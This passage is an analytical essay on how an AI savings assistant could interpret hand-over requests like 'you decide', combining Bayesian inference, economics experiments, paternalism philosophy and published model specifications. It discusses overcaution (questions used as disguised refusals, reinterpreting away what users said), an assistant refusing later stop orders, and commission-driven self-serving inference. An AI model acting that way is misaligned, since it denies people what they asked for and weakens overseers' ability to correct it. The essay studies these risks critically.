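| Why someone might say it | What they would probably welcome |
|---|---|
| Trust: they think the assistant chooses better than they do | The assistant's choice, for as long as it goes on choosing well |
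| Indifference: the accounts all look the same to them | Any reasonable choice, without questions |
| Fatigue: they can't face thinking about it this week | A choice about this deposit, or a safe way to put it off |
| A wish for advice: they want to know what the assistant would do | A recommendation with reasons, before any money moves |
| Politeness: they have a view but don't want to seem demanding | A question that makes the view easy to state |
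| A considered transfer: they have thought it over and want to give up the job | A full takeover |

The reasons can overlap, since someone can be worn out and also trust the assistant. But a response that suits one reason can be wrong for another. Someone who wanted advice would be alarmed if the assistant had already moved their money, while someone who had thought hard about handing over the decisions would be annoyed to get a list of options.

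Consumer researchers have studied a similar remark, "I have no preference", which people make when choosing a film or a restaurant together. In *You Must Have a Preference*, Kim, Zwebner and colleagues found in six studies that listeners think the speaker has a preference and is keeping it quiet. People generally assume instead that the remark politely lets the other person follow their own taste, according to the American Marketing Association's *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (2023). In NoCamels, an Israeli news site, Zwebner adds that the remark makes the choice harder and can even lead the listener to pick something they like less.

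These findings describe what listeners infer, and those inferences may be wrong. Listeners would also suspect a hidden preference in someone who truly doesn't mind which film they see, so an assistant that copied human listeners could keep looking for preferences that don't exist.

*Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes a related study, which found that people often hide their preferences in order to seem easygoing when the person asking would like to hear them. The exception is when the asker has a strong preference and is happy to follow it. An assistant has no preference of its own about, say, savings accounts, so it is more like the asker who wants an answer. The principal also has no preference to defer to, so this politeness should be rarer than it is between friends, though some people will still say "whatever you think" out of habit.

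### Wanting an outcome and wanting to decide

"Put the deposit in the easy-access account" is a request for a particular outcome, whereas "You decide about the deposit" hands over the choice and leaves the outcome open. Many requests combine the two. For example, "Put it wherever you think is safest" states the aim and hands over only the choice of means.

An assistant can learn that someone likes to decide only if its model can represent that preference. Suppose the designer describes each course of action only by where the money ends up. Then the 3% account gets the same score whether the principal or the assistant picked it. A principal who turns down the assistant's help, studies the accounts for an evening and picks the one it would have chosen appears to have wasted their time. The designer can fix this by recording who made each choice as well as what they chose. Otherwise the wish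 to decide is a missing feature, like the objection to tobacco, and the assistant will misread it as a preference between accounts.

Several experiments suggest that the model should include this feature. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different question correctly. Participants separately estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Going by those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

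People varied widely around this average. In an earlier working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay something for control, and some would pay to avoid it. Over 80% followed a consistent rule, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below some fixed amount. Telling participants more about their partner's ability made little difference to the premium, so they weren't just avoiding partners whose skill they couldn't judge.

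*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a method for separating the value people put on deciding for its own sake from the value of the better results that deciding might bring them. A large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond any such benefit.

People seem to feel the same way about machines. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the result. A principal who resists a full takeover might therefore be content if they could adjust the amounts.

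No participant in these experiments had asked somebody else to take over. Those in the control-premium study were mostly students betting on $20 prizes, and the partner only answered a question but chose nothing for them. People who say "you decide" are also unlikely to be typical, because those who least enjoy deciding have the most reason to say it. The results are therefore more useful for setting the assistant's expectations before it receives such a request than for interpreting the request.

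### A request that seems to prove the assistant right

Jeon and colleagues don't discuss hand-over requests. The calculations here extend their model to one, using invented numbers.

A person who says "You decide" is asking for whatever the assistant would do on its own, which depends on what it already believes. Jeon and colleagues model leaving a robot's off switch alone in the same way.

Write *b* for the assistant's current belief, ξ_b for the plan that looks best under that belief and ξ_p for what the principal would choose. If those are the only two options, then

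$$P(\text{"you decide"}\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r(\xi_b))}{\exp(\beta\,r(\xi_b))+\exp(\beta\,r(\xi_p))}.$$

A principal is more likely to say "you decide" under reward functions that score the assistant's plan above the principal's own choice. Hearing this therefore leads the assistant to give more weight to reward functions under which its plan is good. But the assistant chose the plan because it already expected it to be good, so the request appears to confirm what it thought.

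Suppose the assistant's plan is worth 2 to the principal if the assistant's beliefs are right and 0 if they are wrong, while the principal's own choice is worth 1 either way. With β = 1, the principal hands over the decision 73% of the time if the beliefs are right and 27% of the time if they are wrong. An assistant that started at even odds is therefore 73% sure, after a handover, that its beliefs are right.

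This calculation assumes that deciding takes no effort. For a tired principal, the effort of deciding might reduce the value of their own choice by 3, from 1 to −2. They would then hand over the decision 98% of the time if the assistant's beliefs are right and 88% if they are wrong, so the same request raises the assistant's confidence in its beliefs only from 50% to 53%.

Enjoying the decision has the opposite effect, because a person who enjoys it gives something up by handing it over.

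| Principal | Hands over if beliefs are right | Hands over if beliefs are wrong | Assistant's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired: deciding costs 3 | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Neutral about deciding | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Likes deciding: worth an extra 0.15 | 70% | 24% | 74% |
| Loves deciding: worth an extra 3 | 12% | 2% | 87% |

The extra 0.15 is 15% of the value of the principal's own choice, which is about the top of the range Owens and colleagues measured. A liking of that size hardly changes the inference, but fatigue removes most of it.

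Usually the assistant doesn't know whether the principal is tired. If it thinks a tired principal and a neutral one are equally likely, the request raises its confidence in its own beliefs from 50% to 60%, and the probability that the principal is tired from 50% to 65%. With these numbers, "you decide" is better evidence about the principal's state than about how well the assistant understands the principal.

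Even 60% is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the principal knows what the assistant would do. Somebody watching a robot can see where it is heading, but somebody who says "you decide" often doesn't know which account the assistant has in mind, in which case their words can't depend on whether it is a good one. Suppose only one neutral principal in five knows the plan, and the rest hand over the decision half the time, whatever the plan is. The assistant's confidence should then rise only to 55%.

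The error grows if the principal repeats the request. An assistant that assumes a neutral, well-informed principal multiplies its odds of understanding them by about 2.7 each time, so after hearing "you decide" in five successive months, it is 99% sure that it does. If the principal was tired every time, the same five requests justify only 63%. Even that is too high if all five came from one long spell of exhaustion, because applying Bayes' rule to each request separately would count a single cause five times. An assistant that is 99% sure has little reason to consult the principal again, so it is less likely to find out that it was wrong.

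Telling the principal the plan makes their answer more informative. If the assistant says it would put the deposit in a one-year bond and the principal replies "fine, go ahead", they have at least chosen between options they knew about. But a tired person might say "fine" to anything, so the assistant still shouldn't treat this as strong approval.

The principal's choice of how to respond, a meta-choice, is also evidence. When someone who could easily have named an account says "you decide" instead, it suggests that they would rather not choose. An assistant should therefore update its beliefs about who should decide much more than its beliefs about which account is best.

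### How much the principal is handing over

The assistant still has to work out how much the person meant to hand over by saying "From now on, you decide about my savings". Suppose it considers three possibilities. The person may want the assistant to make all savings decisions from now on, to decide only about the deposit that matures on Friday, or to help while the person keeps the final choice. The assistant estimates how common each wish is and how often someone with that wish would make this request. To get the last column, it multiplies the two figures in each row and divides each product by the sum of the products.

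| What the principal wants | Before the request | Chance of using these words | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing transfer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| This decision only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Help, while keeping the choice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The probability of a standing transfer triples, because someone who wants one is six times as likely as anyone else to use these words. In the first savings calculation, that ratio was 2.7.

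The assistant can be surer about Friday than about later months. Someone who wants to hand over the decision every month and someone who wants help just this once both want the assistant to choose an account on Friday, so the probability that it should do so is 80%. The probability that it should also choose next month, without a new request, is 60%. A sensible assistant could therefore choose the account for Friday's deposit and ask about later months when it reports its choice.

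The words "from now on" strongly affect the inference. If the principal had said only "You decide", the assistant might expect that phrase from 20% of people who want a standing transfer, 50% of those who want a single decision and 20% of those who want help. The probability that the principal wants a standing transfer would then fall from 20% to 12.5%, and a single decision would be most likely, at 62.5%.

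The figures for careless speakers matter just as much. People who are fed up tend to exaggerate, and someone who has spent an hour comparing interest rates may say "from now on" when they mean "today". If 30% of people with either of the narrower wishes would use the broad sentence, instead of 10%, each of the three possibilities has a probability of one third. An assistant could reasonably use the higher figure for a request that arrives late at night during a frustrating task, and the lower one for a request the principal has written out with a list of accounts.

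The experiments on decision rights are relevant to choosing the starting probabilities. If most people value deciding for its own sake, the starting probability of a standing transfer may need to be lower than 20%. If it is 10%, with the other two wishes at 45% each, the broad sentence raises it to only 40%. This effect is much larger than the one percentage point that an average liking for control added to the assistant's confidence in its plan. But the control-premium study also found people who would rather not be in charge, and an assistant that has seen a principal put off every financial decision for years has good reason to start above 20%.

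Later behaviour can correct a wrong guess. Suppose another deposit matures a month later and the principal writes, "What are my options this time?" The assistant might expect that message from 10% of people who wanted a standing transfer and 50% of the others. The probability that the principal wanted a standing transfer drops from 60% to 23%. The original words may still authorize the assistant to act, but it now has good evidence that the principal expects to be involved.

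### The right to decide and the work of deciding

The person might also be handing over the work of deciding without giving up the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options will approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Bosses responsible for too much lose control this way and end up approving many projects that are not the best ones for them.

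Their model shows when the right to overrule is worth having. Let *p* be the probability that the principal learns enough to compare the options and *q* the probability that the agent does. The best option is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth γ*B* on average, where γ is at most 1 and is higher when the two want similar things. If the principal keeps the right to decide, they pick the best option whenever they are informed and otherwise approve the agent's proposal. Leaving out the effort of becoming informed, this is worth

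$$pB+(1-p)\,q\gamma B.$$

If the principal gives up the right for good, the agent picks its favourite whenever it is informed, and the principal's knowledge helps only when the agent has none. This is worth

$$q\gamma B+(1-q)\,pB.$$

For given values of *p* and *q*, keeping the right to overrule is better by *pq*(1 − γ)*B*. The right helps only when both sides know the options and would choose differently. With *q* = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, a principal who looks into one savings decision in ten gains 0.018*B* by keeping it, while one who looks into eight in ten gains 0.144*B*.

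Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If this raised *q* from 0.9 to 0.95, the principal who looks into one decision in ten would get slightly more by delegating, 0.765*B* instead of 0.748*B*. This argument probably applies poorly to an AI assistant, whose thoroughness needn't depend on whether somebody might reject its recommendation. Without that benefit, the principal gains nothing in the model by giving up the right to overrule, because they can keep it without using it.

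This suggests that many people who say "you decide" want to hand over the work of deciding but keep the right to overrule. But the model leaves out the burden of responsibility. Someone who keeps that right may still worry about whether to use it, and the participants who paid to avoid control may have wanted to escape that worry.

The distinction also affects how an assistant should interpret the principal's earlier behaviour. Suppose the principal approved the assistant's last twelve recommendations within seconds. The assistant already had real authority over those decisions, and the approvals are weak evidence that the principal liked what it chose. When the principal then says "From now on, you decide", they may just be asking it to stop seeking approvals that never meant much.

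Aghion and Tirole add that a boss can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. A principal may expect the same arrangement without spelling it out. For example, they would be glad not to hear about £500 transfers, but would be astonished if the assistant put half their savings into a house without telling them.

### "Do the right thing"

The broadest request to hand over decisions doesn't name a subject. Alignment researcher Seth Herd's post *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) is about AI systems that developers hope will be safe because they do what people tell them. In the discussion of the post, a reader asks whether people could tell a superintelligent system of this kind to "Take autonomous action to do the right thing" and then never need to instruct it again. Herd replies that the difficulty is how the system would understand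 "the right thing". He thinks that if developers get the design right enough, following instructions leads smoothly to a system that acts on human values and still accepts correction.

Whether a request to do the right thing would end instruction-following depends on how the system treats the next instruction. Herd worries that current training teaches models to complete the last instruction they received. A capable system that cared only about fetching coffee would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a new goal it would not fetch the coffee. That conflict ends once the coffee arrives, but doing the right thing is never finished, so a system that cared only about completing that instruction could refuse all later ones.

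Herd's tentative solution is a ranked list of standing orders. The system's first priority is to shut down when told to, its second is to stay open to future instructions, and its third is to carry out the latest instruction. An instruction to "do the right thing" would then rank third, and the principal could replace it later. Herd says the list feels uncomfortably like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current models can already prioritise several goals fairly well.

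Another reader argues that such a list might be unnecessary. To follow instructions perfectly, a system has to do what the principal's values imply that they meant, so it is in effect acting on those values. Since the principal would want it to stop when asked, every instruction would implicitly include "stop if I tell you to". A different commenter answers that people's values don't have a single correct interpretation. Someone who keeps trying and failing to give up smoking may really want to quit and be making a mistake with each cigarette, or may really want to smoke and be making a mistake by trying to quit. A system told to "do the right thing" for this person would still have to choose between these interpretations, and the instruction doesn't specify which one to use.

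Herd accepts that perfect instruction-following would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values, but considers instruction-following much more forgiving of errors because the principal can explain further and the system can ask questions. This is a good argument for ordinary instructions. It is weaker when a principal says "do the right thing" and walks away, because clarification stops just when the system's task becomes as broad as possible. The naive update is also most misleading here, because the instruction calls for whatever the system already believes to be right, and nobody who gives it can foresee everything the system would do.

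In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Herd suggests that an AI system's goal could be "a pointer to someone else's goals". This helps to separate two ways of obeying the instruction. A system could work out the principal's values once and act on that stored copy from then on, or it could keep referring back to the principal, so that what counts as right changes when they change their mind. An assistant that takes the first approach with somebody's savings would still be investing for a move abroad years after they had decided to stay. With the second approach, the principal has handed over the choices, but the assistant still serves their current wishes, and a later "stop" still counts as an instruction.

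A principal could try to give up even that by adding, "and ignore me if I tell you to stop." Someone who tends to panic and sell when markets fall might sincerely want this. Under Herd's ranking, the assistant would have to refuse that part of the request, because a later order to stop would take priority. The person can still get much of what they want by putting the money in a fixed-term deposit, where the bank enforces the commitment and nobody has to build an assistant that ignores its principal.

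## The risks of taking a hand-over request literally and of reinterpreting it

On the earlier figures, an assistant that hears "From now on, you decide about my savings" should think it 60% likely that the person wants a standing transfer, but it still has to decide what to do about Friday's deposit. It could take the request literally and accept the full transfer that the words describe, or it could reinterpret the request and act on a narrower or different wish that it infers. There are reasonable arguments for both policies, but either can serve the person badly.

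### The argument for taking over

The literal policy rests on three premises:

1. The savings belong to the principal, who is free to let somebody else manage them.
2. The request covers all the savings and has no end date.
3. A principal who meant something narrower will notice the mistake and take the decisions back.

The premise about ownership fails if some of the money belongs to somebody else. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a man who has made himself a slave and kills a stranger on his owner's orders. The man is still responsible, because he could never give away the stranger's right to live. Similarly, a wife can't hand over her husband's share of a joint account.

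The premise about scope is right about what the words mean, but on the same figures 40% of the people who say them want to hand over less. The request also leaves some things unspecified, such as whether the assistant may borrow against the savings. An assistant that always chose the widest reading would give itself powers that the person never thought about.

Relying on the principal to put things right is riskier still. If the assistant locks the deposit into a five-year bond, the principal can start making the decisions again the next morning but can't get the money back then. The principal also has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the assistant starts out 50% sure that it understands what the principal wants, and hears no complaints for six months. If it assumes that the principal reads every monthly statement and would object to a bad one half the time, it becomes 98% sure.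 If it thinks that only one principal in five reads the statements, it becomes only 55% sure.

After a principal hands over decisions, the assistant has fewer of the principal's choices to learn from, and those choices might have exposed a misunderstanding. John Stuart Mill describes a similar loss in *On Liberty* (1859). He treats a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds what they chose desirable, or at least bearable. But people who sell themselves into slavery can no longer leave, so their staying is no evidence that the arrangement suits them. A principal who renews the assistant's authority every few months keeps providing evidence, because each renewal is a new choice.

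The principal may also get worse at judging the results. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) warns that adults who lose the right to choose for themselves soon lose the ability too. He was arguing against states that overrule people for their own good, but giving up choices willingly could have the same effect. Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, points out that people with GPS lose no real power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Forgetting how to compare interest rates is probably similar. It is more serious if the principal can no longer tell whether the assistant is doing a good job, because they then won't know when to step in.

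### The argument for a narrower reading

The argument for reinterpretation starts from the 40% who want less than they ask for. If the assistant can identify them, it can give them what they meant instead of what they said, and they will be better off.

But most people in the example do mean what they say. An assistant that narrowed every such request would fail them to protect the others.

The assistant may also find it hard to judge who wants a takeover and who only wants advice without favouring itself or its maker. A company that earns commission on funds benefits if its assistant concludes that people want a takeover, while a company that fears lawsuits benefits if its assistant concludes that they only want advice. Rewarding an assistant for sales or for avoiding complaints can train it to make the convenient inference, even if nobody intends to deceive. Mill thought people should generally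 be free to advise others as they like, but he was less sure about advisers who make a living from promoting something harmful, such as gambling, because they can't be impartial. An assistant should require stronger evidence for an inference that suits it than for one that doesn't.

Acting on what people meant rather than what they said can turn into overruling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines it as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that they will be better off or safer. An assistant that openly declines to take over arguably doesn't interfere, since the person can look for help elsewhere. But one that agrees and then manages only the deposit does interfere, because the person stops looking after the rest of the money, believing that the assistant is doing it.

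### "You didn't really mean it"

Reinterpretation is most dangerous when nothing the principal says could count as evidence against it. Suppose the assistant suspects that the person only wants help with the deposit, and they reply, "No, I mean all my savings, every month." If 80% of people who want a standing transfer would say this, but only 5% of people who don't, the reply multiplies the odds that this person wants one by 16, raising the probability from 60% to 96%.

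But the assistant might assume that tired people insist just as firmly whatever they want, and put both figures at 80%. The probability then stays at 60%. If the assistant makes the same assumption about every possible reply *u*, so that

$$P(u\mid\text{transfer})=P(u\mid\text{no transfer})\quad\text{for all }u,$$

then the principal can't change its mind by saying anything at all.

Some tired people do insist on things they don't want, so the assumption isn't always absurd. But the assistant needs evidence for it, and should settle on it before hearing the answer. One safeguard is to list in advance the replies that would convince the assistant that the person wants a full transfer, since there is no point in asking if no reply would.

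The philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes the political version of this mistake in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He accepts that we can know what would be good for someone better than they do, and that overriding them is sometimes justified. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that their "real" selves have already chosen what they openly resist. An assistant that makes this claim can overrule people while denying that it has done so.

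Some appeals to a person's deeper wishes are easier to test than others. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, and judging them mistaken by an outside standard. If the principal wrote last month, "Don't let me hand over my savings when I'm upset," the assistant can show them the message and ask which instruction stands. It has no such message to show if it has only imagined what a wiser version of them would want.

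### Scores for three responses

The assistant can take over, return a list of options, or choose for Friday and then ask about later months. The scores in this table are invented. The last column uses the earlier beliefs of 60% for a standing transfer and 20% for each of the narrower wishes.

| Response | Person wants a standing transfer | Person wants this decision only | Person wants help | Expected score |
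|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | 10 | −10 | −30 | −2.0 |
| Make this decision and confirm the scope | 6 | 8 | −5 | 4.2 |
| Return options | −5 | −2 | 8 | −1.8 |

Taking over is the best response for 60% of people, but it has the lowest average because it does so much damage to the other 40%.

Now let *p* be the probability of a standing transfer, and split the remainder evenly between the other two wishes. Taking over is worth 30*p* − 20, and making one decision is worth 4.5*p* + 1.5. Taking over is therefore better only if

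$$p>\frac{21.5}{25.5}\approx 84\%.$$

The assumption of an even split hardly affects this threshold, which is 82% if everyone else wants a single decision and 86% if everyone else wants help. The assumption matters much more for the list of options. With an even split, the list is the best response only when *p* is below 12%, but if everyone else wants help, it is best whenever *p* is below 54%.

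The scores also have a large effect. Each row of the next table shows the original example with one change and the same even split.

| Change | Probability of a standing transfer above which taking over is best |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Taking over from someone who wanted help costs 100 instead of 30 | 93% |
| People who want a transfer hardly mind confirming it (9 instead of 6) | 96% |
| People who want a transfer resent confirming it (2 instead of 6) | 73% |
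| The principal can easily revoke the takeover (losses of 2 and 8) | 62% |
| The assistant can only take over or return options | 61% |

A designer could justify very different policies by adjusting numbers that nobody has measured. At a belief of 60%, taking over isn't the best option in any row, but it comes very close in the last two. The result also depends on comparing different people's gains and losses. In the original table, the harm of alarming someone who wanted help is three times the benefit of relieving someone of an unwanted job. That ratio is a value judgement, which evidence about what the person meant can't settle.

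A conflict of interest can also go unnoticed in the scores. If training on commission added 7 points to every takeover, taking over would score 5, more than any other response, even though the assistant's beliefs about the principal hadn't changed.

### Making a takeover easy to undo

When the principal can easily revoke the takeover, taking over scores 4.0 at the original beliefs and making one decision scores 4.2, so either response is reasonable. But the principal needs more than the right to say "stop", because the assistant may already have tied up the money. For the first three months, the assistant could keep a £20,000 deposit in an account that the principal can empty at any time. If that account pays one percentage point less than a bond, the precaution costs about £50. Short reports to the principal would also help.

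A person who really wants a permanent transfer loses little under this arrangement. Feinberg similarly argues that people who want to serve a master for life can do so without a binding contract, and can still leave if they change their minds.

Mill thought people should be able to withdraw from almost any commitment, except perhaps agreements about money. In the savings example, that exception fits a bond, which is a contract with a bank, better than the assistant's authority to buy bonds.

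Some people want protection from their own later orders. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse to untie him, because Odysseus had asked them to guard against that change of mind. But Odysseus named the danger, and it ended once the ship had passed. A user who says "From now on, you decide about my savings" names no danger and sets no end, so the request doesn't give the assistant a reason to ignore a later "stop".

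### When a question is worth asking

The assistant could also ask about the scope before doing anything. If the person answers accurately, it can choose the best response to the person's actual wish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.2 points on average. Without asking, the best it can do is 4.2, so asking is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes from the person are worth less than 5 points.

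Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formula for this rule, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also follow. The net value of a question *q* is

$$\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c,$$

where *b* is the assistant's current belief, *b_y* is its belief after the answer *y*, *V* is the expected score of the best action under a belief, and *c* is the cost of the question to the user. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, provided it is positive.

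Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. An assistant that is 80% sure can reasonably guess which font someone wants, but not whether they want to sell their shares. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule that weighs the stakes matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relies on the language model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an overconfident model would ask too few questions.

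Asking about scope is less useful if people answer carelessly. If half of them would reply "whatever you think" regardless of what they want, the value of asking falls from 5 points to 2.5. Asking is also less useful when the request is already clear. If the assistant is 95% sure that the person wants a standing transfer, an accurate answer adds only 1.4 points, or 0.65 if the takeover is easy to revoke.

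The length of a message also matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty up to a word limit, then a penalty that rises steadily until the message is twice that long. By this measure, one short question about the scope would probably incur no penalty, while a long questionnaire about risk would incur a large one.

The person may already have answered the question in an old message. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, ask, or work on other parts of a task. The model includes separate penalties for the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 25% to 17% after one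 failure and to 10% after two.

Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. The savings assistant could ask about the scope on Tuesday and compare accounts until the answer comes. If it found the answer in an old message, it could withdraw the question. However, Wang and colleagues assume that people's answers are always correct, which makes asking look better than it often is.

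Approval requests can stop protecting people when they come too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

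A question becomes a way of refusing when no answer would change what the assistant does, or when the person has already answered it. Such a question wastes the person's time. Plainly declining would be better, since the person could look for help elsewhere. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) generally count clarifying questions in an assistant's favour in *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. But they concede that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer.

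### Checking a choice without replacing it

Mill's example of justified interference is stopping a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, anyone may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should warn the person and then let them decide, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

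Feinberg develops this into a view called *soft paternalism*. Others may stop someone from harming themselves only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. They should check whether the choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise, and the check should be stricter when the possible harm is larger, likelier or harder to undo. A hurried message is therefore enough authority to move money between two easy-access accounts, but not to put a lifetime's savings into property. People don't have to prove that they are competent, and their own account of what they want counts as evidence.

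The assistant should correct the person's factual mistakes but not try to change their values. If the person thinks the assistant can predict interest rates, or doesn't realise that they could hand over just one account, correcting the mistake makes their choice more voluntary. If they understand all this and still prefer losing £500 a year to spending an evening a month on their savings, the assistant has nothing left to check.

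Dworkin would allow somewhat more interference. He is inclined to think that an ordinary driver who finds a seat belt too inconvenient to fasten is weighing the inconvenience irrationally, and that rational people would accept some restrictions as insurance against such errors. An assistant that took the same approach might decide that free evenings can't be worth £500, and so replace the person's choice with its own. Dworkin recognises that arguments about rationality can disguise disagreements about values, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on authorities that want to restrict people and requires them to use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive. For an assistant, that usually means giving a warning or suggesting a short delay.

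Mistakes about facts can also be hard to identify. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that Feinberg's view would make a choice involuntary whenever someone misjudged the best way to reach a goal. Feinberg replies that Arneson also has to separate mistakes that undermine a choice from those that don't, and that people may rely on their own judgement about facts that are scientifically controversial. Most predictions about investments are at least that uncertain, so the principal is entitled to prefer one fund to another. But a fund's fees aren't a matter of opinion, so the assistant should correct a mistake about them.

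### Three hard cases

A retired fund manager writes, "Manage the £40,000 in this account. Use index funds only, buy nothing I can't sell within a week, report every month, and stop when I tell you." These terms define the scope and make the hand-over easy to revoke. If the assistant is 95% sure the manager means it, taking over scores about 9.3, while making one decision and confirming the scope scores 5.8, so the assistant should take over without asking again. Replying with only a list of funds would leave the manager with the work they wanted to hand over. If the manager had asked it to put everything into one company's shares, the assistant could explain the risk once and then comply.

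A recently widowed person writes at three in the morning, "I can't cope with any of this. You decide about my savings." Such a message is weaker evidence of a settled wish for a permanent transfer, and the assistant should be much more careful about anything hard to undo. But distress doesn't make every choice involuntary. Feinberg notes that a bad headache can cast doubt on someone's consent to something complicated, but not on their decision to take an aspirin. Similarly, an exhausted person may be capable of choosing not to think about a deposit this week.

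The assistant could put the deposit in an easy-access account, explain that nothing else is urgent, and ask about the rest in a few weeks. Dworkin suggests a similar cooling-off period for irreversible decisions that people make while afraid or depressed. Returning a list of options would hand back the task that the person couldn't face, even though it may look more respectful.

A user's gratitude wouldn't show that the assistant had been right to take over completely. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. About one in 300 conversations contained evidence of severe vulnerability. Some users deferred to the assistant with phrases such as "you know better than me", and others sent messages that it had written for them and later regretted it. The researchers don't regard deference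 as harmful in itself.

In the last case, the assistant has declined to take over, chosen an account for Friday's deposit and asked how much the person meant to hand over. The person replies, "I said all of it. Please take over." With the earlier figures, this clear answer raises the probability of a standing transfer to 96%. Even with the original heavy losses, taking over then scores 8.8, compared with 5.8 for making another single decision. A second "You decide" that ignored the question would be weaker evidence of a standing transfer.

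The assistant should now take over within the limits of its permission, starting with steps the person can reverse. If it still can't, perhaps because its provider doesn't allow it to trade, it should say why. The person can then find another service, which they are less likely to do if the assistant tells them they don't really want one.

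## How current AI assistants are told to read such requests, and what they do

An assistant's response to "From now on, you decide about my savings" depends partly on its developer, which trains it and sets limits that users can't remove. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Neither company uses the mathematics of reward inference in these descriptions, but both explain how a model should interpret loose wording and how far a user's permission extends.

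### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and from pleasing the user. They want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions, so an instruction serves as evidence of those.

Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments. But users also have authority over their own affairs, so if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is a mistake, Claude can object but should then do it the programmer's way. The same applies to a principal who still prefers cash after hearing the case for an index fund.

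Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may want to learn programming or may just want a working program. Under this standard, a principal could permanently stop comparing interest rates if they don't mind losing the habit. Claude also has to predict what the person would think on reflection, and it could get that wrong while believing it was respecting their wishes.

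Anthropic generally prefers to develop good judgement in Claude rather than give it strict rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule against ever deciding for users might have the same effect. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check than rules, and they favour rules where mistakes would be severe.

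Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, regardless of what Claude estimates people want. For example, the people responsible for overseeing Claude may tell it to stop an action. This aim applies "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", so such an order still applies when Claude thinks it has nothing left to learn. This directly addresses the problem of fully updated deference, although a written aim doesn't guarantee that training achieves it.

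### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives authority a more explicit structure. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build applications, then instructions from users. A model should follow each instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one or with a later one of the same rank. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

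OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey by asking what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone who uses its models. The instruction hierarchy also makes it simple to withdraw permission, since a later instruction such as "Stop managing my money" replaces the earlier one.

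Models still have to infer what an instruction means. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks them to consider the intent and context behind the literal wording. Someone who pastes an error message without a question probably wants an explanation. Someone who seems to have left out a "not" may want the opposite of what they typed, so the model should check before doing anything where a mistake would be serious. Models should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, which works like a prior over reward functions and lets the model avoid asking trivial questions.

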